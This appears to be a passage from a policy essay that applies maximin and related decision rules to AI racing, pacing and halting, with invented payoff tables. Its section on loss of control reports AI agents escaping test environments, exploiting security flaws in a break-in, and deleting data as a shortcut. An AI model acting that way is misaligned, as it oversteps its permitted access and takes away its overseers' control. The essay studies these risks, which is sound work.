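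A forecaster's good record in other fields does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates rare dangers, yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that people already worried about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would push the estimates up.

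Their political premise is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They still want governments to act, and favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that this premise would invalidate a large part of existing law. Governments regulate pandemics and climate change without precise probabilities. He argues that they can justifiably use maximin when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and that AI is a prime example. He does not rely on maximin alone, since he accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the estimated loss of innovation outweighed the harms prevented. At the time he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed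 basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later that month.

Tokson also thinks that the estimates have some basis. He divides extinction from AI into three steps: people build AI that is generally more capable than they are, it does not share their goals, and it displaces them. Each step has partial precedents. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted all of it instead, because that was quickest. Humans, the most capable species so far, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) gives further examples of AI that did not do what people wanted, and argues more broadly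 for regulating AI as a technology instead of one application at a time.

Tokson's use of these estimates is in tension with his case for maximin. If multiplying them gives a usable probability, a government can compare expected values and does not need maximin. If it doesn't, the survey he cites, in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, adds little precision. That survey is also hard to reconcile with the tournament, where the median AI expert put the chance at 3%. His argument is stronger if he uses the estimates only to show that the danger is realistic. They may be good enough for that, but not for an expected-value calculation.

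Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI undermines the expected-value case for restricting AI, but not the maximin case, because if they are right, Rawls's condition on probabilities holds. They also say that restrictions on development would probably increase the risk, and one reader asked in a comment how they could be confident about that while rejecting everyone else's estimates. The two sides differ most clearly on the burden of proof. Tokson would let a government act on a serious warning, while Narayanan and Kapoor want the government to justify the warning first to those whose freedom it limits.

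Narayanan and Kapoor have since turned to alternatives. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In May 2026, the institute published their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened, especially if less restrictive measures are available. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

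Resilience is attractive under uncertainty because it helps however likely an attack is. But the 2026 essay is mainly about people who misuse AI. Better patching would also make it harder for an AI system to escape control, though it is less clear how a society would recover once it could no longer correct its AI systems. The essay appeared two months before the July break-in, and Tokson's case dates from 2024, when there was much less evidence of AI agents escaping their test environments.

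### Sunstein's objections and his two questions

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020), a legal scholar who once headed the White House office that reviews regulations, calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes three exceptions. The first is when the worst outcome is so bad, or so probable, that ordinary cost–benefit analysis would also recommend avoiding it. The second is a "fat tail", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The third is Knightian uncertainty. In later work, he considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, from weakest to strongest.

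The weakest objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, of course they should pay. Sunstein largely accepts this. Rawls's condition that people care little for gains makes maximin easy to defend, but it applies to few real disputes because removing a danger usually requires giving up a lot. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Using maximin in such cases requires abandoning the condition, and he finds it far from obvious that people should do that.

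Another familiar objection is that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. The economist Richard Musgrave wrote in 1974 that people might well give up part of a guaranteed minimum for a chance of larger gains. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong under pure Knightian uncertainty, where there are no probabilities and so no risk to be averse to. The objection is stronger when the range of probabilities is known and low. If officials knew that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05%, a rule requiring them to prevent it whatever they had to give up would be hard to defend.

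The economist Milton Friedman, among others, rejected Knightian uncertainty because people act as if they had probabilities. Sunstein agrees that they do, but points out that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers and still face uncertainty, just as people do. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no good basis for an answer.

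The objection he takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%, which weakens the case for plain maximin. He agrees that such uncertainty is "pretty rare", but thinks we are living with some of the exceptions. AI may be one of them. The tournament produced a range, but it was a spread of guesses, and nobody has shown that the true probability must lie between the experts' low and high estimates.

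Before using maximin, Sunstein would ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by following maximin. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first. That is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. Answering these questions requires a rough idea of how much better or worse each outcome is, but not probabilities.

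In the payoff table, a government that switches from racing to agreed pacing raises its worst score from 0 to 35 and lowers its best score by only 5 points. The large gain and the small loss both favour caution. If it switches from racing to stopping alone, its worst score rises by 20 points and its best score falls by 20, so the choice depends on how much more extinction matters than lost benefits. Most people would give extinction far more weight. But Sunstein warns that new technologies may also bring "miracles", extraordinary benefits of uncertain probability that mirror the worst cases. Someone who expects AI to end most disease would say that the table greatly understates the benefits lost in a halt.

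The cost also grows with the number of dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. If the society spends heavily to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the likely dangers. He concludes that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. Still, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He gives AI as one example.

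### How realistic a worst case must be

Maximin gives full weight to every state on the list, so its recommendations depend heavily on who can add states to it. Gardiner therefore considers only credible threats. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises an argument in which the philosopher Neil Manson showed what happens without such a limit. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, then the possibility that the precaution itself might cause a catastrophe is a reason not to take it.

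Manson's argument resembles an old reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal recommended belief in God because disbelief might bring eternal suffering, and the reply is that there might equally be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In AI policy, agreed pacing might delay the one system able to stop a pandemic that kills everyone, but racing might lead to the same pandemic. Nobody can rule out either possibility, and together they give no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

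Requiring more evidence solves this problem, but Turner and Hartzell point out that the precautionary principle is meant to help when the science is uncertain. If officials demand too much evidence before they recognise a threat, they cannot use the principle in those cases.

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, reached a similar conclusion about maximin as a formal version of the principle. Far-fetched scenarios have to be excluded, but a principled cutoff is hard to find. Precaution also has to apply symmetrically, so a government that counts remote dangers of racing must count equally remote dangers of restraint. The result also depends on how people frame the decision. Hansson warns that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness". For example, a government might tighten chip controls, speed up military AI and reduce contact between scientists, each time to guard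 against a rival's lead. Each step might look cautious by itself, but together they could make war more likely.

Several philosophers have tried to say how much evidence of a possible harm should be required before taking precautions. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, doubt that anyone has a satisfactory answer. They argue that if the same evidence is required however bad the harm would be, it is hard to explain why a possible catastrophe deserves special treatment. But if the requirement depends on severity, somebody has to judge how bad the harm would be, and people's interests differ. A regulator may regard the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species as severe, while a construction company does not. Letting the most worried person decide would set the standard of evidence far too low. Averaging everyone's judgements would leave it nearly constant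 whatever the real danger, since the two sides tend to exaggerate in opposite directions.

Almost everyone would regard a permanent loss of control over AI as terrible, but whether one country's lasting dominance is a catastrophe depends on which side is judging. A standard based on severity therefore needs to specify whose view counts.

Carter and Peterson's other puzzle concerns doubts about the risk estimate itself. Nearly everyone agrees that some risks are too small to bother with, such as a one-in-19-billion lifetime chance of cancer from a food additive. Suppose a scientist puts the risk from some substance at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion, so the substance appears safer the less reliable the estimate is, which is clearly wrong. If officials set separate limits for the risk and for the reliability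 of the estimate, a tiny change in reliability can reverse the decision even when the estimated risk is far lower.

In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Jeroen Hopster (2021) sets a minimum standard of evidence that every threat has to meet, however terrible it would be. Claims that 5G phone networks cause serious illness do not meet it, so the number of people who use phones is irrelevant. Severity matters only for threats that meet this standard, and among those, worse harms require less evidence to justify precaution. If a realistic range for the chance of catastrophe runs from 0.001% to 10%, Hopster would treat 10% as the realistic worst case.

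He also defends multiplication, provided that people first settle which outcome they are discussing. If the worst realistic rise in the North Sea this century is 2 metres, weak evidence for that figure makes it less credible, but is not a reason to expect 3 metres. Multiplication works here because the doubt is about evidence of danger. In Carter and Peterson's example, the doubt is about evidence of safety, and multiplication leaves out the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong. If the true risk were one in 10,000 when the estimate is wrong, the overall risk would also be about one in 10,000. A government should therefore worry less about AI escaping control when the argument for that danger is doubtful, but worry more about a model when the test showing it is safe is doubtful.

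Hopster's two-step standard seems more useful for policy, even though where to set the minimum remains a matter of judgement. He suggests several signs that a possibility is real: scientists understand how it could happen, independent lines of evidence support it, good experts agree, and similar things have happened before. It also matters whether the system in question is likely to produce surprises. He had climate change in mind, but the same signs can help assess both AI fears.

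### Evidence for loss of control

How people might lose control of AI is fairly clear. Developers reward AI systems for results, and a system can learn to get those results in ways that nobody intended. If it is also good at finding security flaws, it may get around the measures meant to contain it. The agents in the July break-in did both. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre on technology and security, thought that such an event had been coming and that it exposed a large gap in AI policy (Toner 2026, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*).

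Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the break-in as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out an attack of this kind. Safety experts concluded that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's rules. One mark of that level is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity.

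According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures by late August. One careless company therefore cannot explain the pattern. But these incidents do not show AI systems trying to take power. In September, Anthropic assessed that its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that they were in a real environment. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined.

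The harm was also limited. EU law recognises four kinds of serious AI incident: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, only the last is plausible in the Hugging Face case. In KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*, the head of Utah's AI office said the dangers had not yet appeared as "a real extinction level risk".

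Experts disagree about the size of the danger, but less about whether it deserves attention. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, far above the one-in-a-billion level at which regulators might ignore a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would give these numbers little weight, and the tournament took place well before the 2026 incidents. Without the numbers, a government still has a plausible mechanism and several independent partial precedents, which are enough to treat loss of control as a realistic possibility. The evidence for extinction is weaker, because extinction requires further steps that no incident has yet shown. AI systems would have to resist every attempt to stop them, and then destroy humanity or let it die.

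### Evidence for lasting rival dominance

A rival could also become dominant if AI speeds up AI research. A country with a small lead could turn it into a large one, then use its more capable systems to gain overwhelming military or economic power. Amodei's account of recursive self-improvement in 2026 gives some support to the first part of this scenario. But rival dominance is the relevant kind of catastrophe only if it lasts, and the evidence that it would last is much weaker.

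Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay counts against the worst case in which one country gets far ahead in AI and stays there. They argue that the main techniques for building AI are widely known, that no physical bottleneck compares to enriched uranium, and that adversaries can match the most advanced systems within months. Models that anyone can download are also only months behind. Narayanan and Kapoor make these points to show that governments cannot keep dangerous AI scarce for long, but if they are right, a large lead would be equally difficult to keep. However, a few months could come to mean much more. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed.

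Technological leads have only sometimes given countries lasting control over their rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but it did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. Industrial technology, however, helped a few European states rule much of the world for generations. Neither case is a close precedent, because neither involved a technology that could improve itself.

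Some who make the political case for speed largely take for granted that losing a lead is dangerous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how fears of falling behind in a technological contest between the United States and China support arguments against strict regulation, and contends that deregulating to win undermines security. That is a reason to doubt the remedy, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary, because a country can be right to fear a rival's dominance and still make itself less safe by racing.

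By Hopster's signs, loss of control currently has better evidence than lasting rival dominance, because people have seen its early stages in several organisations. The case for lasting dominance depends more on a plausible mechanism, and people disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. It is still much more credible than Manson's invented disasters. A government that counts extinction from AI as a relevant worst case because of its mechanism and some partial precedents would struggle to exclude lasting dominance, which also has both. Hansson's demand for symmetry applies here, because requiring proof for one fear while accepting a plausible story for the other would decide the policy before anyone had compared the options.

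## What maximin says when every policy can end in catastrophe

If loss of control and rival dominance are both realistic, every policy has a terrible worst case. The three-state payoff table hid this problem because it left out state 4, in which AI is hard to control and the rival races. Somebody then builds an uncontrollable system whatever the government does. If the government races, either side may build it. If the government paces or stops, the rival does. With extinction scored as 0, the full table is:

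| Policy | State 1: controllable, rival restrained | State 2: controllable, rival races | State 3: hard to control, rival restrained | State 4: hard to control, rival races | Worst score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Agreed pacing | 85 | 35 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Stopping alone | 55 | 20 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 36.25 |

Each policy's worst score is now 0, so maximin ranks all three equally. Choosing among them by lottery doesn't break the tie, because any lottery also scores 0 in state 4.

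### Forbidding everything or permitting everything

People often confuse maximin with a simpler rule that forbids any option that could end in catastrophe. The two rules fail in opposite ways here. The simpler rule forbids all three policies, which results in what Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* defines as paralysis, a situation where no choice is permissible. A government can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that in effect lets its AI companies race.

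Maximin only compares policies with each other. It permits any policy whose worst score is at least as high as that of every other policy, so it permits all three and gives a government no basis for choosing among them.

Under the prohibition, opponents can block any proposal by pointing to the catastrophe it might lead to. Companies keep training models while officials look for a policy that nobody can block, so the delay favours the status quo, which at present is mostly racing. Under maximin, officials can choose a policy for commercial or electoral reasons and truthfully say that the rule allows it.

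This problem also arises outside AI. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* lists it among the serious difficulties for maximin: removing one worst case can create other risks that are just as uncertain. A government creates such risks when it unilaterally stops developing AI to avoid losing control of its own systems.

### How one point can decide the policy

Exact ties are rare, but better estimates would not settle the matter. Suppose analysts give stopping alone a score of 1 in state 4, perhaps because extinction would come a few months later. Nobody can measure a one-point difference between two versions of human extinction, yet maximin now picks stopping alone, because its worst score is 1 and the others' is still 0. Stopping alone also has the lowest average of the three policies, 36.5. Compared with pacing, it scores 30 points lower in state 1 and 15 lower in state 2, but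 10 higher in state 3 and 1 higher in state 4.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) draws an odder conclusion from the same difficulty, that under maximin we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He points out that nobody can reduce such risks to zero. For example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could be about to reach Earth and destroy it. The worst case of every action is therefore that everyone dies soon, so maximin recommends whatever would be best if that were about to happen.

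Bostrom's joke works because he counts the good things people enjoy before the end, while the table gives every extinction the same score. Counting them can change which policy maximin picks. Suppose racing brings a few years of new medicines and rising incomes before people lose control, worth 2 points in states 3 and 4. Pacing brings smaller gains before the end, worth 1 point in state 4, and stopping alone brings none. The worst scores are then 2, 1 and 0, so maximin picks racing. But if how long people survive matters more than how well they live in that time, the extra points should go to stopping alone. Both assumptions are plausible, but they concern life before extinction rather than how to prevent it.

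One reply to Bostrom is that some futures may be worse than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a dictator in charge of a permanently stable world regime, whose society could be anything from "maximally good" to "maximally bad". If a future of lasting misery is possible, people following maximin should prevent it instead of enjoying themselves.

The reply answers the joke but doesn't break the tie. Suppose a rival's permanent rule could be worse than extinction, so that stopping alone scores −50 in state 2 instead of 20. Maximin then rules out stopping alone but still ranks racing and pacing equally. A government that wins the race, or one that polices a pacing agreement, might also become such a dictatorship. If every policy can lead to −50, they all tie again at that score. Maximin would also rank an action certain to cause human extinction, which scores 0 in every state,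 above any policy with even a remote possibility of −50. Someone who fears these futures needs a rule that accounts for how likely they are.

### Breaking the tie without probabilities

When the worst scores are equal, leximin compares the second-worst scores, which are 0 for racing, 35 for pacing and 20 for stopping alone, so it picks pacing. But this helps only when the tie is exact. If stopping alone scores 1 in state 4, leximin picks it, as maximin does.

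A government might reasonably decide to ignore small differences. It could treat worst scores within 5 points of each other as equal and go on to the second-worst. But this can send it round in circles:

| Option | Worst score | Second-worst score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 10 |

A beats B because their worst scores are close and A has the better second-worst score. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because C's worst score of 8 is more than 5 points above A's 0, so the government prefers another option to whichever one it picks.

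Leximin's choice can also depend on how finely an analyst divides the states. In a simpler table, racing might score 0 if AI is hard to control and 60 if the rival races, while stopping alone scores 60 and 0. Leximin ranks these two policies equally. If an analyst splits the first state into "AI deceives its developers" and "AI escapes through a security flaw", racing has two zeros and stopping alone has one, so leximin picks stopping alone. If the analyst instead splits the rival's race into an open one and a secret one, leximin picks racing. In the four-state table, pacing wins however anyone splits the states, but a government could easily face a table where the split changes the result.

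Minimax regret handles state 4 better than maximin and leximin do, because none of the three policies has any regret there. The largest regrets are still 70 for racing, 35 for pacing and 50 for stopping alone, so the rule picks pacing. If stopping alone scored one point more in state 4, the other two policies would each have a regret of 1 there, but the largest regrets and the choice would stay the same.

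But minimax regret's sensitivity to the list of options, which was harmless in the three-state table, matters once state 4 is included. Suppose officials consider sabotaging the rival's data centres. That scores 80 in state 4, where it stops the rival just in time, and 5 in every other state, where it starts a needless war. Its largest regret is 85, so the rule does not pick it. But adding this option, which nobody should choose, brings back the tie between racing, pacing and stopping alone, because each now has a largest regret of 80, in state 4.

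### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Philosophers working on climate change have looked for a principle between maximin and ordinary averaging. Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, starts from the United Nations climate convention, which urges precaution without stating a principle for it. Critics say that weak versions of the precautionary principle are empty, and that strong ones are poorly justified and lead to inconsistent choices. Bognar thinks a principle based on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit is worth more the worse off the person who receives it, can guide precaution instead.

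In an interview with Marshall, *What's fair about disability, rationing health care, ageing and overpopulation*, he explained that governments would compare the generations affected by each climate policy and give more weight to improving the situation of the one that would end up worse off. He says this means giving more priority to avoiding the worst outcomes, though he admits he is simplifying greatly. The approach is less extreme than maximin because benefits to people who are better off still count.

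A rough version for the AI table treats the four states as equally likely and averages the square roots of each policy's scores. An improvement from 0 to 25 then counts as much as one from 25 to 100. The averages are about 4.5 for racing, 5.7 for pacing and 5.1 for stopping alone. Pacing again scores highest, but racing, which came second on the plain averages, is now last.

But extinction, unlike a climate disaster, leaves no later generation. The worse-off generation after a climate disaster is alive, though poor, and a government can ask how much a policy would help it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for people never to exist. If it isn't, Bognar's principle gives extra weight only to those alive when the catastrophe happens, and most of what people fear about extinction gets no priority.

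In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak gives extra weight to a policy's worse possible consequences but still gives some to the better ones. She argues for this partly on the grounds that governments choose for future people whose attitudes to risk they do not know. She presents the approach as an alternative to the precautionary principle, one that often recommends similar policies but also accounts for the downsides of precaution.

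To apply the idea to the table, we can assume the states are equally likely and rank each policy's scores from worst to best. With invented weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, racing scores 18.75, pacing 27.5 and stopping alone about 20.9. Pacing scores highest under any weights that never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one, unless the worst outcome gets all the weight, as in maximin. The result depends much more on the assumption that the states are equally likely than on the exact weights.

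### Minimising the chance of catastrophe

When no policy can rule out catastrophe, an obvious response is to choose the one that makes it least likely. Bostrom recommends this instead of maximin. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

If only extinction counts as a disaster, maxipok rejects racing. Racing scores 0 in states 3 and 4, while stopping alone and pacing score 0 only in state 4. Racing is therefore more dangerous if state 3 is possible at all, and nobody needs to estimate how likely it is. The rule can't choose between pacing and stopping alone, even though pacing does much better if AI turns out to be controllable.

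Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a similar rule in 2021 that adds a tie-break. It picks the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe and, if two policies tie, the one with the higher expected value. If the states are equally likely, this rule picks pacing over stopping alone.

The answer changes if rival dominance also counts as a catastrophe. By Bostrom's definition, it counts only if it is permanent and drastically damages humanity's prospects. He would classify even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as a disaster humanity could recover from. But suppose the rival's dominance in state 2 would meet that definition under both pacing and stopping alone. Those policies then end in catastrophe in states 2 and 4, and racing does in states 3 and 4. All three end in catastrophe in state 4, so the rule picks racing if state 2 is more likely than state 3, and rejects it if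 state 3 is more likely.

This brings back the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without. In the earlier estimates, state 1 has a probability of 0.4 and state 4 has a probability of 0.1. The probability of state 3 is between 0.05 and 0.40, and state 2 has the remainder.

| Probability of state 3 | Chance of catastrophe if racing | Chance of catastrophe if pacing or stopping alone |
|---|---|---|
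| 0.05 | 15% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 20% |

A cautious government might choose the policy whose highest chance of catastrophe is lowest. That policy is racing, at 50%, compared with 55% for the others. With the same probabilities, maximin over expected values picked pacing. The rules disagree because the first rule treats a score of 35 under a dominant rival as just as bad as extinction. Anyone who thinks people could still live decent lives under such a rival should not count the two as the same kind of outcome.

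The threshold for catastrophe therefore matters a great deal. If scores up to 20 count as catastrophic, stopping alone is catastrophic in state 2 and pacing is not, so pacing has the lowest chance of catastrophe, or ties for the lowest if state 2 is impossible. If scores up to 35 count, the policy with the lowest chance depends on the probabilities of states 2 and 3. Stefánsson illustrates the difficulty with a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. Its advisers agree on the highest number of extra patients who might need intensive care, and the government decides that the economic benefits of staying open are worth that risk. Then an unreliable expert says there could be one more patient, which would bring the total to the number the government defined as catastrophic. Under Bartha and DesRoches's rule, no economic benefit could now justify staying open.

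Stefánsson argues that a vague boundary is no better, because it leads either to circular choices, like those among A, B and C, or to paralysis. He accepts for the sake of argument that extinction may have a sharp boundary, since humanity either survives or does not. But rival dominance comes in degrees, from moderately more power for a few years to complete power for ever. Minimising the chance of catastrophe is therefore much easier to defend for extinction than for dominance.

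*Beyond Existential Risk* objects to maxipok even where the boundary is clear. Suppose that small terrorist groups can build weapons able to kill everyone, and that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing the value of civilisation by 5%. If *V* is the value of the future when civilisation survives without such a government, the expected value is 0.99*V* without the government and 0.95*V* with it. Maxipok still recommends the world government, because only the reduction in extinction risk counts under that rule.

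Defenders of maxipok could reply that nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless, so a 5% loss is unrealistic. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this, partly because groups with very different values might divide the future's resources between them. That objection seems fair when the policy is a permanent system for controlling AI, which could reduce the risk of extinction but still leave people worse governed.

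Applying maximin to a range of probabilities avoids some of these problems, and it can break the tie with surprisingly little information. Suppose a government knows only that state 4 is at most 90% likely. Racing's lowest expected value is then 0, because state 3 might account for all the remaining probability. The lowest expected value is 2 for stopping alone and 3.5 for pacing, the latter when state 4 has a 90% chance and state 2 has a 10% chance. Maximin therefore selects pacing, which has the highest minimum.

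The extra point that decided the policy under plain maximin now matters much less. If stopping alone scores 1 in state 4, its lowest expected value rises to 2.9, still below pacing's 3.5. Stopping alone overtakes pacing only if state 4 could be more than 93.75% likely. If the government can't rule out that state 4 is certain, the rule gives the same answer as plain maximin.

### How Barnett and Scher rank four dangerous paths

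*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four strategies that could each end in catastrophe, yet still reaches a firm conclusion. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers extinction likely if anyone soon builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every important task.

Under *Off Switch and Halt*, countries jointly build the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI projects, then use them to stop the most advanced AI development worldwide, perhaps for decades. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere. *Light-Touch* leaves most decisions to companies. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, great powers hold each other back by threatening to attack any AI project that gets too far ahead.

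The halt is a much stricter form of agreed pacing. Under the national project a state races, while the light-touch path leaves companies racing each other. Barnett and Scher rate each path on four kinds of catastrophe. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
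| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Even a path with a low risk of extinction could end in extinction, so maximin would rank all four paths equally. A rule against any policy that could end in catastrophe would forbid them all, including the halt. Barnett and Scher prefer the halt and call the other three "reckless and dangerous". They can do so because "low", "mid" and "high" are rough judgements of risk, and the halt is no worse than any other path in any column. It is therefore the best of the four however someone weighs war, dictatorship and extinction against each other.

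The same reasoning puts Threat of Sabotage ahead of the US National Project, since it is no worse on any risk and better on two. But it can't rank Light-Touch against either. Compared with the US National Project, for example, Light-Touch has a higher risk of misuse and lower risks of war and lock-in. To rank those two, someone would have to decide how much each risk matters, and probably replace the labels with numbers.

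The ranking therefore depends on only a little information about probabilities, but that information has to be right. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. Someone who thinks that researchers can solve the control problem while companies keep building would rate the risk of losing control much lower on the other paths. The halt's advantage in that column would then shrink or disappear, and its costs would matter more. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI as one of those costs but don't include it in their four risk ratings.

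A more serious difficulty is that the ratings are for a halt that succeeds. Barnett and Scher say that a halt would be difficult to implement, and a government can choose only to attempt one. If the attempt fails and the world stays on the light-touch path, the risk of misuse is high, whereas under Threat of Sabotage it would have been low. So an attempted halt is no longer the safest option in every column, and its merits depend on how likely it is to succeed. Barnett and Scher's answer is to build the off switch first. Countries that disagree about the need for a halt could still want the ability to stop a dangerous project, and some of the monitoring would be useful against terrorism even without a halt.

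The order of events also affects the risk of authoritarian lock-in, the one risk of the halt that MIRI does not rate as low. MIRI's *Summary*, which describes the situation as of April 2026, says that any safe path requires some coordination and so gives fewer parties control over AI. MIRI considers the risk of lock-in relatively low if countries build the off switch together, but more severe if the halt comes after something like a US national project has already given one party a decisive advantage.

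The ratings also depend on whose dominance counts. Barnett and Scher's lock-in column covers harmful regimes in general, and they rate the US National Project's risk as high. An American official who fears only Chinese dominance would probably rate that project's risk lower, and might rate the halt's risk higher because China could cheat. The halt would then be better than the project on loss of control but worse on dominance, and the official would have to weigh the two risks against each other.

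In the four-state table, the official can do this by comparing expected values. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of the first three states, racing is better than agreed pacing when 5*p*₁ + 35*p*₂ is greater than 60*p*₃. The probability of state 4 does not matter because both policies score 0 there, unless the government's choice changes how likely that state is, for example by making the rival more willing to hold back.

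## The worst-case argument for racing

Two officials can apply maximin to the same payoff table and choose different policies if they disagree about which dangers are real. Suppose one is confident that engineers can control AI but doesn't trust China. She considers only states 1 and 2, where the worst scores are 70 for racing, 35 for agreed pacing and 20 for stopping alone, so she picks racing. Her colleague worries about losing control but expects China to hold back. He considers only states 1 and 3, where the worst scores are 0 for racing, 60 for agreed pacing and 55 for stopping alone, so he picks pacing.

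| What the official fears | States considered | Racing | Agreed pacing | Stopping alone | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racing rival | 1, 2 | 70 | 35 | 20 | Racing |
| Loss of control | 1, 3 | 0 | 60 | 55 | Agreed pacing |
| Either, but not both at once | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 35 | 20 | Agreed pacing |
| A racing rival, and loss of control only if the rival races | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing (a tie) |

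The last row describes a fatalist, who accepts that AI may be hard to control but thinks that the rival would then build it anyway. Maximin produces a tie, but racing scores at least as well as the other policies in all three states, so any sensible tie-break would favor it. An advocate of racing therefore only has to rule out state 3, in which AI is hard to control and the rival holds back, and doesn't have to believe that AI is safe.

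The first official hardly needs maximin, because racing is the best policy in both states she considers and she would choose it under any of the earlier rules. Her colleague does need a rule, because racing beats pacing by 5 points in state 1 but loses by 60 in state 3. If he maximized expected value, he would prefer pacing once the probability of state 3 exceeded 1 in 13. This contrast between the officials depends on the invented scores. If haste caused accidents that cut racing's score in state 1 from 90 to 80, pacing would do better there, and the first official would need maximin too.

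Hansson's demand for symmetry counts against both short lists. An official who leaves out a possible state of the world needs evidence that it won't happen, and confidence in engineers or in China is not enough.

### Fear of losing to China

Bessent has come closest to arguing for racing from the worst outcome alone. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In both remarks he described how bad defeat would be without saying how likely it was.

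Suppose we take him literally and score a rival's victory as 0, the same as extinction. Pacing and stopping alone then score 0 in state 2, while racing still scores 0 in state 3. Maximin ranks all three equally, but leximin picks racing because its second-worst score is 70, compared with 60 for pacing and 55 for stopping alone. So one can accept that AI might escape control and still argue for racing, but the argument then requires two strong assumptions: defeat would be as bad as extinction, and a rival that cheated on a pacing agreement would win outright before anyone could respond.

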